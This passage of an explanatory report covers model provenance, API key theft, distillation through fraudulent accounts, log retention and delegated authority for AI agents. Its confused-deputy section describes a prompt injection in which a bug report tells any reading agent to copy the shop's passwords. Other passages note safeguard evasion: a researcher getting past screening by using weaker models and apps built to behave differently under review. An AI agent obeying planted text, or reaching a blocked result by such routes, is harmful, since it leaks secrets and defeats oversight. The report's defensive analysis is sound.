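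Comparing answers avoids that requirement but makes more mistakes. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, checks whether two models choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, this method found 80–90% of the true derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The second rate also depends on how many true derivatives are in the test set. An investigator who searched 100,000 unrelated models with a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would get 1,000 false leads.

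Planted fingerprints often survive fine-tuning by someone who does not know about them, but they are less reliable against someone trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues got past all ten fingerprinting schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful. A company that hosts a stolen model could, for instance, filter out odd replies before the investigator receives them.

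A match is a good reason to ask a publisher for its training records, and a weight comparison may be strong evidence by itself. Failing to find a match proves much less, because the publisher may have removed the traces. Even a correct match shows only that two models are related, not who copied the parent model or whether they had permission.

### After an open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up control of the copies that others make. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Deleting the official copy would make the model harder to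 find, but existing copies would remain and would still pass signature checks. The developer could publish a list of withdrawn versions, but this would help only receivers who check it.

The developer still has some legal responsibility after releasing a model openly. The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones.

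Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties too. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. The duties cover only the modification, so the modifier documents its changes and the data it added.

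Few fine-tuners will come close. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token. The Shenzhen institute prepared 10,000 worked examples and trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. One pass over the examples would then take at most

6 × 1.6 × 10¹² × 10,000 × 8,192 ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about a fortieth of the lower fallback figure (3.3 × 10²²). The true number is smaller because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, though the estimate leaves out the institute's first training stage, which would raise it.

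The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it is based on computing power, not danger. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, which usually takes little computing power. Modifications can also add up without any firm passing the one-third threshold. If five firms in turn each use 10% of the original computing power, their modifications together use half of the original amount. Other laws may still apply to these firms, but a receiver may get a modified model without a developer's documentation.

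### A model behind an online service

A customer who uses a model through an online service never receives the model's files, so it cannot hash them. It requests a model by name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. The Shenzhen registry treats the name and the model running under it separately, because the institute may run different versions under one name. A commercial provider could also save money by substituting a smaller or more heavily compressed model.

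If the weights are public, the customer can run its own verified copy and compare the answers. Models choose words partly at random, so the customer has to compare many answers, because two different ones don't show that the models differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses statistics to decide whether two sets of answers came from the same source. It tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's published weights. A difference does not prove cheating, since a provider may have compressed the weights or changed a setting. Passing the test once is not conclusive, because with about ten answers per question it typically caught an altered model 77% of the time.

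A provider that recognises the test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The customer can make the test questions harder to recognise by taking them from its ordinary work and spreading them over several weeks. The recalculation method that Rinberg and colleagues propose against theft of weights could also help, because it checks individual answers. The provider would have to disclose the starting values for the model's random choices.

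A customer has no reference copy of a model whose weights are secret. The customer can save the model's answers to a set of questions when accepting the service, then ask the same questions later. A clear change in the answers would justify asking the provider what happened, but the comparison cannot show that the first answers came from the promised model.

Attestation could give stronger evidence. A protected server would sign a statement containing the hash of the weights it had loaded, and the customer would compare that hash with the publisher's signed manifest. The statement would also have to cover the connection to the customer, or the provider could attest one server and answer from another. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, a research system that uses protected hardware to record a model's training and use. Atlas shares the weaknesses of confidential computing, and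 the researchers add that it ties users to particular suppliers. Until providers offer attestation, a customer can at least require them by contract to name the exact model version and give notice before changing it.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is one of the main public registries of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted about 2 million models on it. In 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Many competing developers use the registry, and Nvidia itself publishes models, runs its own catalogue and sells the chips that many of these models run on.

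If a developer signed a model with its own key, a change in the registry's ownership makes little difference to the check, because the registry cannot alter the files without breaking the signature. Someone who receives an unsigned model relies on the registry for the file and the uploader's name. If Hugging Face adopted Kaggle's design, Nvidia would also be vouching for its competitors' identities.

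A signature does not stop a registry's owner from removing a model or its page, and with it the only public statement of the model's parent. Firms that depend on a model should therefore keep their own copies of the files, the manifest and the model card. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face has offered Safetensors, its file format for storing weights without executable code, to the PyTorch Foundation, so the format may end up under separate control.

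## Granting access through an API

A firm that uses a model through an API has an account, a contract and a key. The account records the customer's name, email address and payment method. The contract sets out what the customer may do with the model and its answers. Most customers accept standard terms, though large ones may negotiate their own. The key is a bearer credential, a long random string that the customer's software sends with every request.

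The account and the contract stay with the firm that signed up, but the key can go wherever somebody pastes it.

### From issue to replacement

Suppose the firm in the invented chain creates a key on 1 March. The provider can show the key once and keep only its hash, which is enough to recognise the key later. An employee saves the key in the settings of the firm's product. A colleague gets it in a chat message for a test, and a contractor copies it along with some code. By June a dozen people and three programs have the key, but the provider has recorded only one hand-off, to the firm.

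For each request, the provider can log the key, the time, the IP address and the model used. It can trace the key to an account and the account to a firm, but it cannot tell which person sent the request. The IP address seldom helps, because requests from a product usually come from the firm's own server, and someone who has stolen a key can send requests through a rented server.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a case of stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion, took their targets' AI keys from the targets' software suppliers. An attacker then used one of the keys for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a log that identified users only by key, the attacks would have appeared to come from the key's owner. The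 owner would not have found the leak by questioning its employees, because the key had leaked from a supplier.

Keys built into products are even easier to steal. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys. A firm that builds its key into an app gives the key to everyone who installs the app, so the firm should keep the key on its own server and have the app send its requests there.

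Firms limit the damage from stolen keys by rotating them, which means issuing a new key and revoking the old one. If a firm does this every 30 days and a thief steals a key at a random moment, the thief can use it for 15 days on average and has a 30% chance of being able to use it for at least three weeks. Weekly rotation would limit the misuse to seven days. It would not help much against a thief who still has access to the supplier's system, since the supplier needs the new key too and the thief could steal it again. Rotation also breaks any program that nobody remembered to update, which gives firms with poor records a reason to delay it.

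Leaks and rotation are easier to handle when each program has its own key and a named employee responsible for it. The firm can also run a gateway that holds the provider's key and gives each employee a personal login. The gateway's log then shows which employee made each request, which the provider's log does not, but an outage at the gateway stops everyone's work. A provider could also require the firm's hardware to sign each request with a private key. An API key copied from a file would then be useless to a thief, but developers would lose much of the convenience of a key they can paste.

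### What a check on a customer proves

Before issuing a key, a provider can check who is asking for it. The checks differ in what they establish:

| Check | What it establishes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Somebody can pay with this card | A stolen card |
| Organisation verification | A company with this name and registration exists | A front company, or an impostor with a real company's papers |
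| Identity document | The applicant has a document in this name and, with a live photo, resembles its holder | A forged document, or a real person paid to open the account |
| Vetted access to cyber or biological functions | An institution or reviewer supports the applicant's stated work | A genuine researcher with an undisclosed purpose |

A stolen key bypasses all four checks, because the provider has already checked its owner. Stricter checks on new accounts therefore make existing customers' keys more attractive to thieves. According to Anthropic, the proxy services that resell Claude where it is not available already use stolen keys, along with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards.

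Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If opening an account requires only card details, the network needs 20,000 card numbers, or fewer if the provider accepts the same card twice. If each account required a different person to show an identity document and take a live photo, the network would have to recruit 20,000 people. Some would probably agree for a fee, but each account would cost much more.

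Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. These applicants often have little paperwork, which may be why the routes were easy to abuse. It also means that stricter checks are hardest for honest students and new companies to pass. Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so it also has to identify a customer's ultimate parent company, and faces the same difficulties as a chip seller.

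The argument for vetted access is that some requests cannot be judged safe or dangerous from their text alone. In its September report, Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, largely with therapeutic aims. The screening software mostly let the work through because the same methods could produce a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

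That conclusion follows if a provider can learn more from an applicant's institution than from the request, and often it can. But an affiliation does not establish intent either. Both researchers' work was part of state-supported programmes, so a reviewer who confirmed their affiliation would still have had to decide whether to trust the state. Vetting also has to cover every model strong enough to matter. Anthropic found that a bird flu researcher, who used an anonymous email address and US servers, avoided the screening on stronger models by using two weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that those models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

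### One customer for the provider, thousands for the firm

A firm that builds a product on a model resells access to it, usually with the provider's blessing. The provider sees one customer and the firm sees thousands, so neither can trace a request alone. Between them they need these records:

| Part of the record | Provider | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The firm's account and key | The user's account and how the firm checked it |
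| Request | A unique request number, time and model version | The provider's request number, time and user's session |
| Content | The text it received and the answer, if the contract allows | What the user typed and what the firm added or removed |
| Response to abuse | Warnings to the firm, limits on the key | Warnings to the user, suspension of the account |

The request number connects the two logs. Suppose the provider reports a harmful request to the firm, whose product sends 50 requests a second. The firm can look up the user at once if it saved the request numbers. If it saved only times, and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds either way, it must search about 200 requests. The firm should also keep the user's original text, because products commonly add instructions before passing a question on, and the provider's copy may not show who wrote which part.

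The firm can also attach a code to each user's requests, such as a random number that stays the same for that user. The provider still doesn't learn anyone's name, but if one of the firm's 5,000 users is sending all the suspicious requests, the provider can see that and ask the firm to suspend that user instead of blocking the whole product. The provider has to trust the firm that each code stands for one person.

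A reseller who hides the resale will not keep such records for the provider. Anthropic found that one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application mentioned a state-associated laboratory, so its text was a better clue to the real user than the account was.

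A provider with a complete log may still not know what a product does with the model's answers. A China-based studio used Claude, through resellers, to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed that the apps advertised the personas as human. A provider would have to examine the product to discover this, and the studio had built features that behaved differently during app store review.

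Hidden resale also harms the reseller's customers. According to Anthropic, proxy operators often save their customers' exchanges without permission and sell them to laboratories that want training data. A developer who buys access through a proxy may therefore be giving these laboratories his company's code without knowing it.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In a February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

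| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

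Metadata here means the information that accompanies a request, not its text. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and says that, in some cases, industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had synchronised traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

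Providers find such campaigns hard to spot partly because the average use per account looks ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach unaided. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports a more extreme example from September. Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and presented the answers as coming from Moonshot's Kimi model. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so no sensible limit on a single account would have stopped it. The provider has to compare accounts and look for shared payment cards, matching schedules or thousands of near-identical prompts.

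A shared payment card connects two accounts to each other but not to a laboratory. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is much stronger evidence of a laboratory's involvement, unless somebody planted it or the researcher was acting alone. The sightings by partners matter most to an outsider because they come from logs that Anthropic does not keep, but the February post does not name the partners or identify the cases they confirmed. It also contains no account records or raw logs, so readers cannot check the attribution or Anthropic's counts.

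Anthropic also had an interest in making the accusation. It competes with the three laboratories, and in the same post it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that building this case might be one reason for the accusation's timing, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. This interest doesn't make the account false, and other companies had reported similar activity. OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee eleven days earlier, and Google had reported attempts to extract its Gemini model's reasoning.

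None of the three laboratories had replied publicly or to reporters when TechInformed published its article. In July 2026, a second dispute began when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). These responses concern the claims about Kimi K3 and do not address the evidence about accounts that Anthropic published in February.

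In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven laboratories in China. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the figures are right, the February disclosure and the tighter checks did not deter the largest campaign.

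A provider has few legal remedies against such copying. It probably has no copyright in its model's answers, TechInformed explains, so it has to rely on its terms of service. To enforce them, it has to prove who was behind the account, and the user may have given a false name. The provider can close the account, but the copier will still have the answers already collected.

### When Cursor changed owner

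A customer can also pass every check honestly and then be bought by an owner the provider does not trust. Cursor, a coding program, sends its users' requests to models from several companies, including OpenAI. According to Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia, SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* dates the completion of the purchase to 14 August. SpaceX already owned xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors.

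OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would do so. It proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and to give Cursor no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it made this decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

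OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", and that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of users' traffic. Musk had also sued OpenAI, so an outsider cannot easily separate OpenAI's concern about the contract from the feud. Still, a provider has good reason to reconsider a customer's access when a rival gains control of that customer, because the rival could then collect the model's answers through an account with a long, honest history.

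IBTimes Australia reports that even after a cancellation of Cursor's contract, users could still have reached OpenAI's models in the program by entering their own OpenAI keys or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Developers who used their own keys would have become OpenAI's direct customers, so OpenAI would have had more users' names than before. But those developers would also have entered their keys into software that SpaceX owned.

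OpenAI never carried out the cutoff, and on 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX replaced the Cursor name with Grok Build on 30 November. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement, which keeps its models in the product, adds its newest ones and includes stronger protections for the use of models and their outputs. Clubic notes that neither company has said what those protections are. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether they address the concern OpenAI raised in August or whether OpenAI mainly wanted to keep the business.

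The change-of-control clause let OpenAI reconsider the customer's access when its owner changed, an option that a check at sign-up does not provide. The clause was easy to use here because a $60 billion purchase gets wide news coverage. The purchase of a small reseller could go as unnoticed as that of a cloud tenant. A provider that wants to know about such sales should require customers to report a new owner within a few days, and should periodically check the ownership of large customers against company registers.

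### How long to keep the logs

A provider can investigate only the requests it still has on record. If it deletes them after 30 days, it can reconstruct three weeks of misuse of a stolen key if somebody notices promptly, but it would lose the early part of a long campaign. If Anthropic had kept logs for 30 days and begun investigating Alibaba's alleged campaign on 1 August, it would have had records of only about the last third of the campaign.

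Some customers have contracts for zero data retention, which require the provider to discard their questions and the model's answers immediately after each reply. A hospital or law firm may be unwilling to use a model otherwise. Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways researchers linked to hostile states evade its controls, and argues that safe access to sensitive capabilities depends on keeping some data. Anthropic does not report how many customers with such contracts abused them, so its report gives no basis for ending zero retention in general.

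The same report shows how much a provider can learn from the logs it keeps. Anthropic's staff read grant applications and progress reports, and found users inadvertently disclosing secrets. They searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and identified about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents this view of its users as valuable to governments. A company with trade secrets may see it as a risk, and also has to consider that a thief could steal the same logs or a court could order the provider to hand them over.

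A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping different data for different periods. Records of the account, key, time, internet address and payment method take up little space and contain none of the conversation, though they reveal when a customer works and how much. With a year of these records, a provider could look for accounts that share a card or a schedule. Finding near-identical prompts requires the text, but software could compare prompts as they arrive and save only those that match a suspicious pattern. This would miss any pattern that nobody thought to look for at the time.

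The case for keeping the text is stronger for sensitive cyber and biological functions, because misuse could do more harm and the provider may need the whole conversation to understand it. A customer that insists on zero retention could still use the model without those functions. A reseller with thousands of unknown users should have to keep the text if the provider does not, or nobody will be able to reconstruct a harmful request. The provider can store a hash of each exchange combined with a random value, and use it to check any text the reseller later produces. If the reseller says it has lost the text, the hash proves only that the text existed.

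## Giving an agent permission to act

The firm's API key does not let an agent change the firm's code, so the firm has to grant that permission separately. How the firm grants it determines how much the agent can access and whose name appears in the log of its actions.

### Three ways to empower an agent

Suppose Dana, a programmer at the firm in the invented chain, wants the agent to fix a fault in the firm's online shop. She can copy her own credential into the agent's settings. The firm can instead give the agent a service account, which is an account for a program. Or the firm's login server can issue a delegated token that names both Dana and the agent.

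| Method | Name in the repository's log | What the log leaves out | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's own credential | Dana | That an agent acted | Everything Dana can |
| Service account | The agent's account | Who asked for the work | Everything the account might need for any user |
| Delegated token | Dana and the agent | What Dana asked the agent to do | Only what the token's scope allows |

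Lending an agent a credential takes a minute and needs no new software. But if Dana lends hers, the agent can edit all 40 repositories that she can, even if the task involves only one. If the agent deletes a file, the log records the deletion under Dana's name, and she has no easy way to prove that the agent did it.

A service account separates the agent's actions from Dana's. If 30 programmers share the agent, though, the log shows the same account for all of them, and that account needs access to every repository any of them might work on. The firm can trace a change to one programmer only if the agent's software separately records who gave each instruction. A service account is accurate for a nightly backup, because no particular user ordered it.

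*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, lists three things an outside service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. The service can't detect the agent behind a lent credential or identify the person behind a service account, so only the delegated token can meet all three conditions. South and colleagues think the mechanism need not differ much from the one that lets a calendar program read someone's appointments, though they want more care because agents act more independently.

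The delegated token works only if the receiving service supports it. If a repository reads both names but logs only Dana's, its record is no better than if she had lent her credential.

### One delegation, token by token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program swaps one token for another. The program sends the login server a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the program that will do the work. It can also name the service that should accept the new token, called the audience, and the scope it is requesting. The server checks the request and, if its policy allows, issues the new token.

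At 10:00, Dana lets the coding agent edit the repository "shop" for an hour. The agent works through a tool server, a program that offers functions such as searching and editing code. The tool server gives the job of writing tests to a second agent, which saves them in the repository. This takes three tokens:

| Call | Subject | Actors, latest first | Audience | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
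| Coding agent to tool server | Dana | Coding agent | Tool server | Read and edit shop | 11:00 |
| Tool server to test agent | Dana | Tool server, coding agent | Test agent | Edit the tests folder in shop | 10:30 |
| Test agent to repository | Dana | Test agent, tool server, coding agent | Repository | Edit the tests folder in shop | 10:15 |

The last token would contain roughly the following fields, although a real one would give the expiry as a number of seconds and include the login server's signature:

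```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "tool-server",
      "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
    }
  },
  "aud": "repository",
  "scope": "shop/tests:edit",
  "exp": "10:15"
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the subject, which remains Dana throughout. The outer "act" field identifies the program now acting, and each "act" nested inside it identifies the previous program. If the repository logs the whole token, a reader can trace the change back through three programs to Dana.

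A token's audience limits where it works. The tool server cannot use the first token at the repository, because the repository should reject a token meant for another service. A program can request a token with several audiences, but the token then carries every requested scope for each audience. With the scopes "read" and "delete" and three audiences, the token carries six permissions, possibly including permission to delete a calendar the agent only needed to read.

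The login server must enforce Dana's one-hour limit at each exchange. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the server gives every new token a standard life of one hour and the tool server asks for one at 10:55, the test agent can keep working until 11:55. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute, so it could run only slightly past the limit.

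### Where the earlier names disappear

The standard permits both delegation, in which the token names the person and the program, and impersonation, in which the program can't be distinguished from the person when it acts within the token's limits. The actor token is optional, and the login server decides whether to put both names in the token it issues. The request in the standard's worked example contains a subject token and no actor token. If a firm copies that request and its server issues an impersonation token, the repository's log will show only Dana. She is still better off than if she had lent her credential, because the token can be narrow and short-lived, but she can't use the log to prove that the program acted and she didn't.

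A server can also name the latest program and drop the earlier ones. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking the path across several exchanges. Their draft proposes six profiles, some of which disclose the full path, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. A firm may want to hide names because a full path reveals to every service along the way which internal systems and suppliers the firm uses. If names are hidden, an investigator would need the login server's records to recover the missing steps.

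Even a complete list of names does not control access. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to a standards mailing list, quotes the standard as treating earlier actors as "informational only". A repository that has banned the coding agent may therefore still accept the test agent's request on the coding agent's behalf. The write-up also describes an attack in which someone with two genuine tokens combines names from both into a path that never occurred. It argues that nobody can detect this from the names alone, and that each step needs its own signature. But login servers normally sign the whole token, so editing it breaks the signature. The attacker would presumably need a server that copies names from the tokens it receives without checking that they belong together.

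The names may be too general to identify the actor. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* separates three identities that existing systems often leave people to infer: the registered software, the person who authorised the work, and the actor exercising that authority. If the firm runs 50 copies of the coding agent at once under one registration, the registration does not show which copy edited the shop.

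*Provable Authority* (2026), a paper on checking who may act for an organisation, summarises a proposal by Chan and colleagues to give each instance, or running copy, of an AI system an ID that links it to an accountable party. The ID must be strongly bound to the instance, because anyone who can copy the agent's software may be able to copy its ID too. Somebody must also keep the list of accountable parties up to date.

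### Authority that can only shrink

In the worked example, each token grants the same permissions as the one before it, or fewer. Without this rule, an agent with permission to read a file could create a second agent with permission to delete it. Token exchange relies on the login server to enforce the rule. Jones and colleagues say that a new token may be narrower, but the format does not prevent a server from issuing a broader one.

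Macaroons, a type of credential developed at Google, build the rule into the credential itself. Each macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a code that covers them. The code comes from an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text, so that nobody without the key can compute the result. The repository starts with a secret key K and computes

c₀ = HMAC(K, "permission 17")

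c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "only the repository shop")

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "only the tests folder")

c₃ = HMAC(c₂, "before 10:15")

Each code serves as the key for the next. The tool server receives the text of the permission, the caveat about the shop, and c₁. It adds the caveat about the tests folder by computing c₂, then passes the longer list and c₂, but not c₁, to the test agent. The test agent can add the time limit in the same way, but it cannot remove the caveat about the folder (Hacking Distributed, 2014), because it would need c₁, which is infeasible to compute from c₂. When the test agent presents the macaroon, the repository recomputes all the codes from K, compares the last one with the one presented, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

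The tool server can narrow a macaroon without contacting the login server, which suits agents that divide up work within seconds. Madden (2024), in a talk on using macaroons with OAuth, explains that the earliest expiry time applies. If the original permission ends at 11:00 and two later caveats end it at 10:15 and 10:45, it stops working at 10:15.

Macaroons have practical drawbacks. They are bearer credentials, and a program that passes on a narrower macaroon still holds the wider one. Their caveats do not show who added them, so a macaroon by itself records less about custody than a token with nested names. Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons and describes the usual software library as quirky and not widely liked.

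Even when an agent gives each helper a lower limit than its own, the helpers' limits can add up to more than the agent was allowed. For example, if an agent may spend €500 and gives each of five helpers a limit of €400, the helpers can spend €2,000 in total. To prevent this, the system in *Provable Authority* reserves each amount against a shared total before it issues a single-use credential. This requires a central record of what the helpers have already spent, which macaroons were designed to work without.

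Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent research, describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session to reject forbidden combinations. The review also notes that a model may choose the scope of the next agent's permissions. The codes then prevent the model from granting more than it has, but it may still grant more than the task needs.

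### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a related problem that occurred about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer, who had no permission to change those records, specified the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler overwrote the file, and the billing information was lost.

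The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare. It used Tymshare's authority to do something that only the customer had asked for. Hardy rejects checking file names as a fix, because customers had good reasons to write to other directories and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare tried adding a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's own solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file. He had no capability for the billing file, so he could not have directed the compiler to it.

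Agents have this problem whenever they read text from strangers. Suppose a member of the public reports a fault in the online shop and adds an instruction for any agent that reads the report to copy the shop's passwords into its reply. The stranger cannot open the password file, but Dana's agent may be able to. The risk is greater if the agent uses a service account, which often has more access than any one user.

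Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. A programmer can decide in advance which capability the compiler uses for debugging output and which for statistics, but an agent's model chooses what to do as it runs, and the stranger's text can influence the choice. The firm can still limit the damage by keeping the password file outside the token's scope. It can also give the task of reading public reports to an agent that has no access to secrets.

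### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says developers now download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. The download count is a better measure of interest than of use, since one developer's automated systems may download a kit many times.

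The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that support authorization and communicate over the web should follow its rules. Programs on the user's own machine that communicate directly should instead get their credentials from their environment, such as the computer's settings. A tool that "uses MCP" therefore does not necessarily check anyone's permission.

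For servers that do follow the rules, the main ones are these:

| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A server must accept only tokens issued for it | Using a token from one server at another | Using a stolen token at the server it was meant for |
| A server must not pass the client's token on to other services | Confusion over which service a token was meant for | Losing Dana's name when the server gets its own token |
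| A client must name the server it wants a token for | Requesting a token for no particular server | Getting an unrestricted token if the login server ignores the name |
| Login servers should issue short-lived tokens | Long misuse after a theft | Long-lived tokens, since this is only a recommendation |
| A server should state the scopes that a request needs | Clients asking for everything to be safe | Broad access if the server offers only broad scopes |

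Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also covers a form of the confused deputy problem. An MCP server may connect many clients to an outside service under a single registration. This could let an attacker with a stolen authorization code get a token without the user's consent. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered client before forwarding the request.

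An agent that lacks a permission can ask for it during the task. If Dana's agent has only read access and tries to edit a file, the server replies that the request needs "edit". The agent should ask for a new token that covers both permissions, so that it keeps its read access. This lets an agent start a task with few permissions, but they accumulate as it asks for more. An agent that needed "delete" once at 10:05 may still have it at 10:55. For a dangerous permission, the firm could use a separate token that expires within a minute.

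The ban on passing tokens along protects the boundary between services, but it leaves a gap in the record. The tool server needs its own token for the repository, and the protocol does not specify how that token should name Dana. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a personal blog post from May, points to an open request for MCP to support token exchange for this purpose, and claims that every company integration currently uses an improvised solution. That is one engineer's view, but the protocol's maintainers describe a similar situation in their November 2026 roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They write that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens" (a refresh token lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again), but they do not say how many servers do this.

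According to the roadmap, MCP authorization is designed for cases where a person with a browser is there to approve access. That works for Dana at 10:00, but not for an agent that runs overnight or creates other agents with less authority. The maintainers plan to work on token exchange, identities for agents, and Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which requires a program to prove that it holds a private key each time it uses a token. The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027 instead of December 2026, and the maintainers do not promise to include any of this work.

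Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, doubts that agents need a new kind of identity system. Companies have long handled background jobs and access on behalf of absent users, and the July version of MCP mostly clarifies how to apply established methods. The roadmap largely supports this view, because it too relies on existing standards. But those standards allow several ways of recording who acted for whom, and companies that choose different ones may be unable to read each other's tokens.

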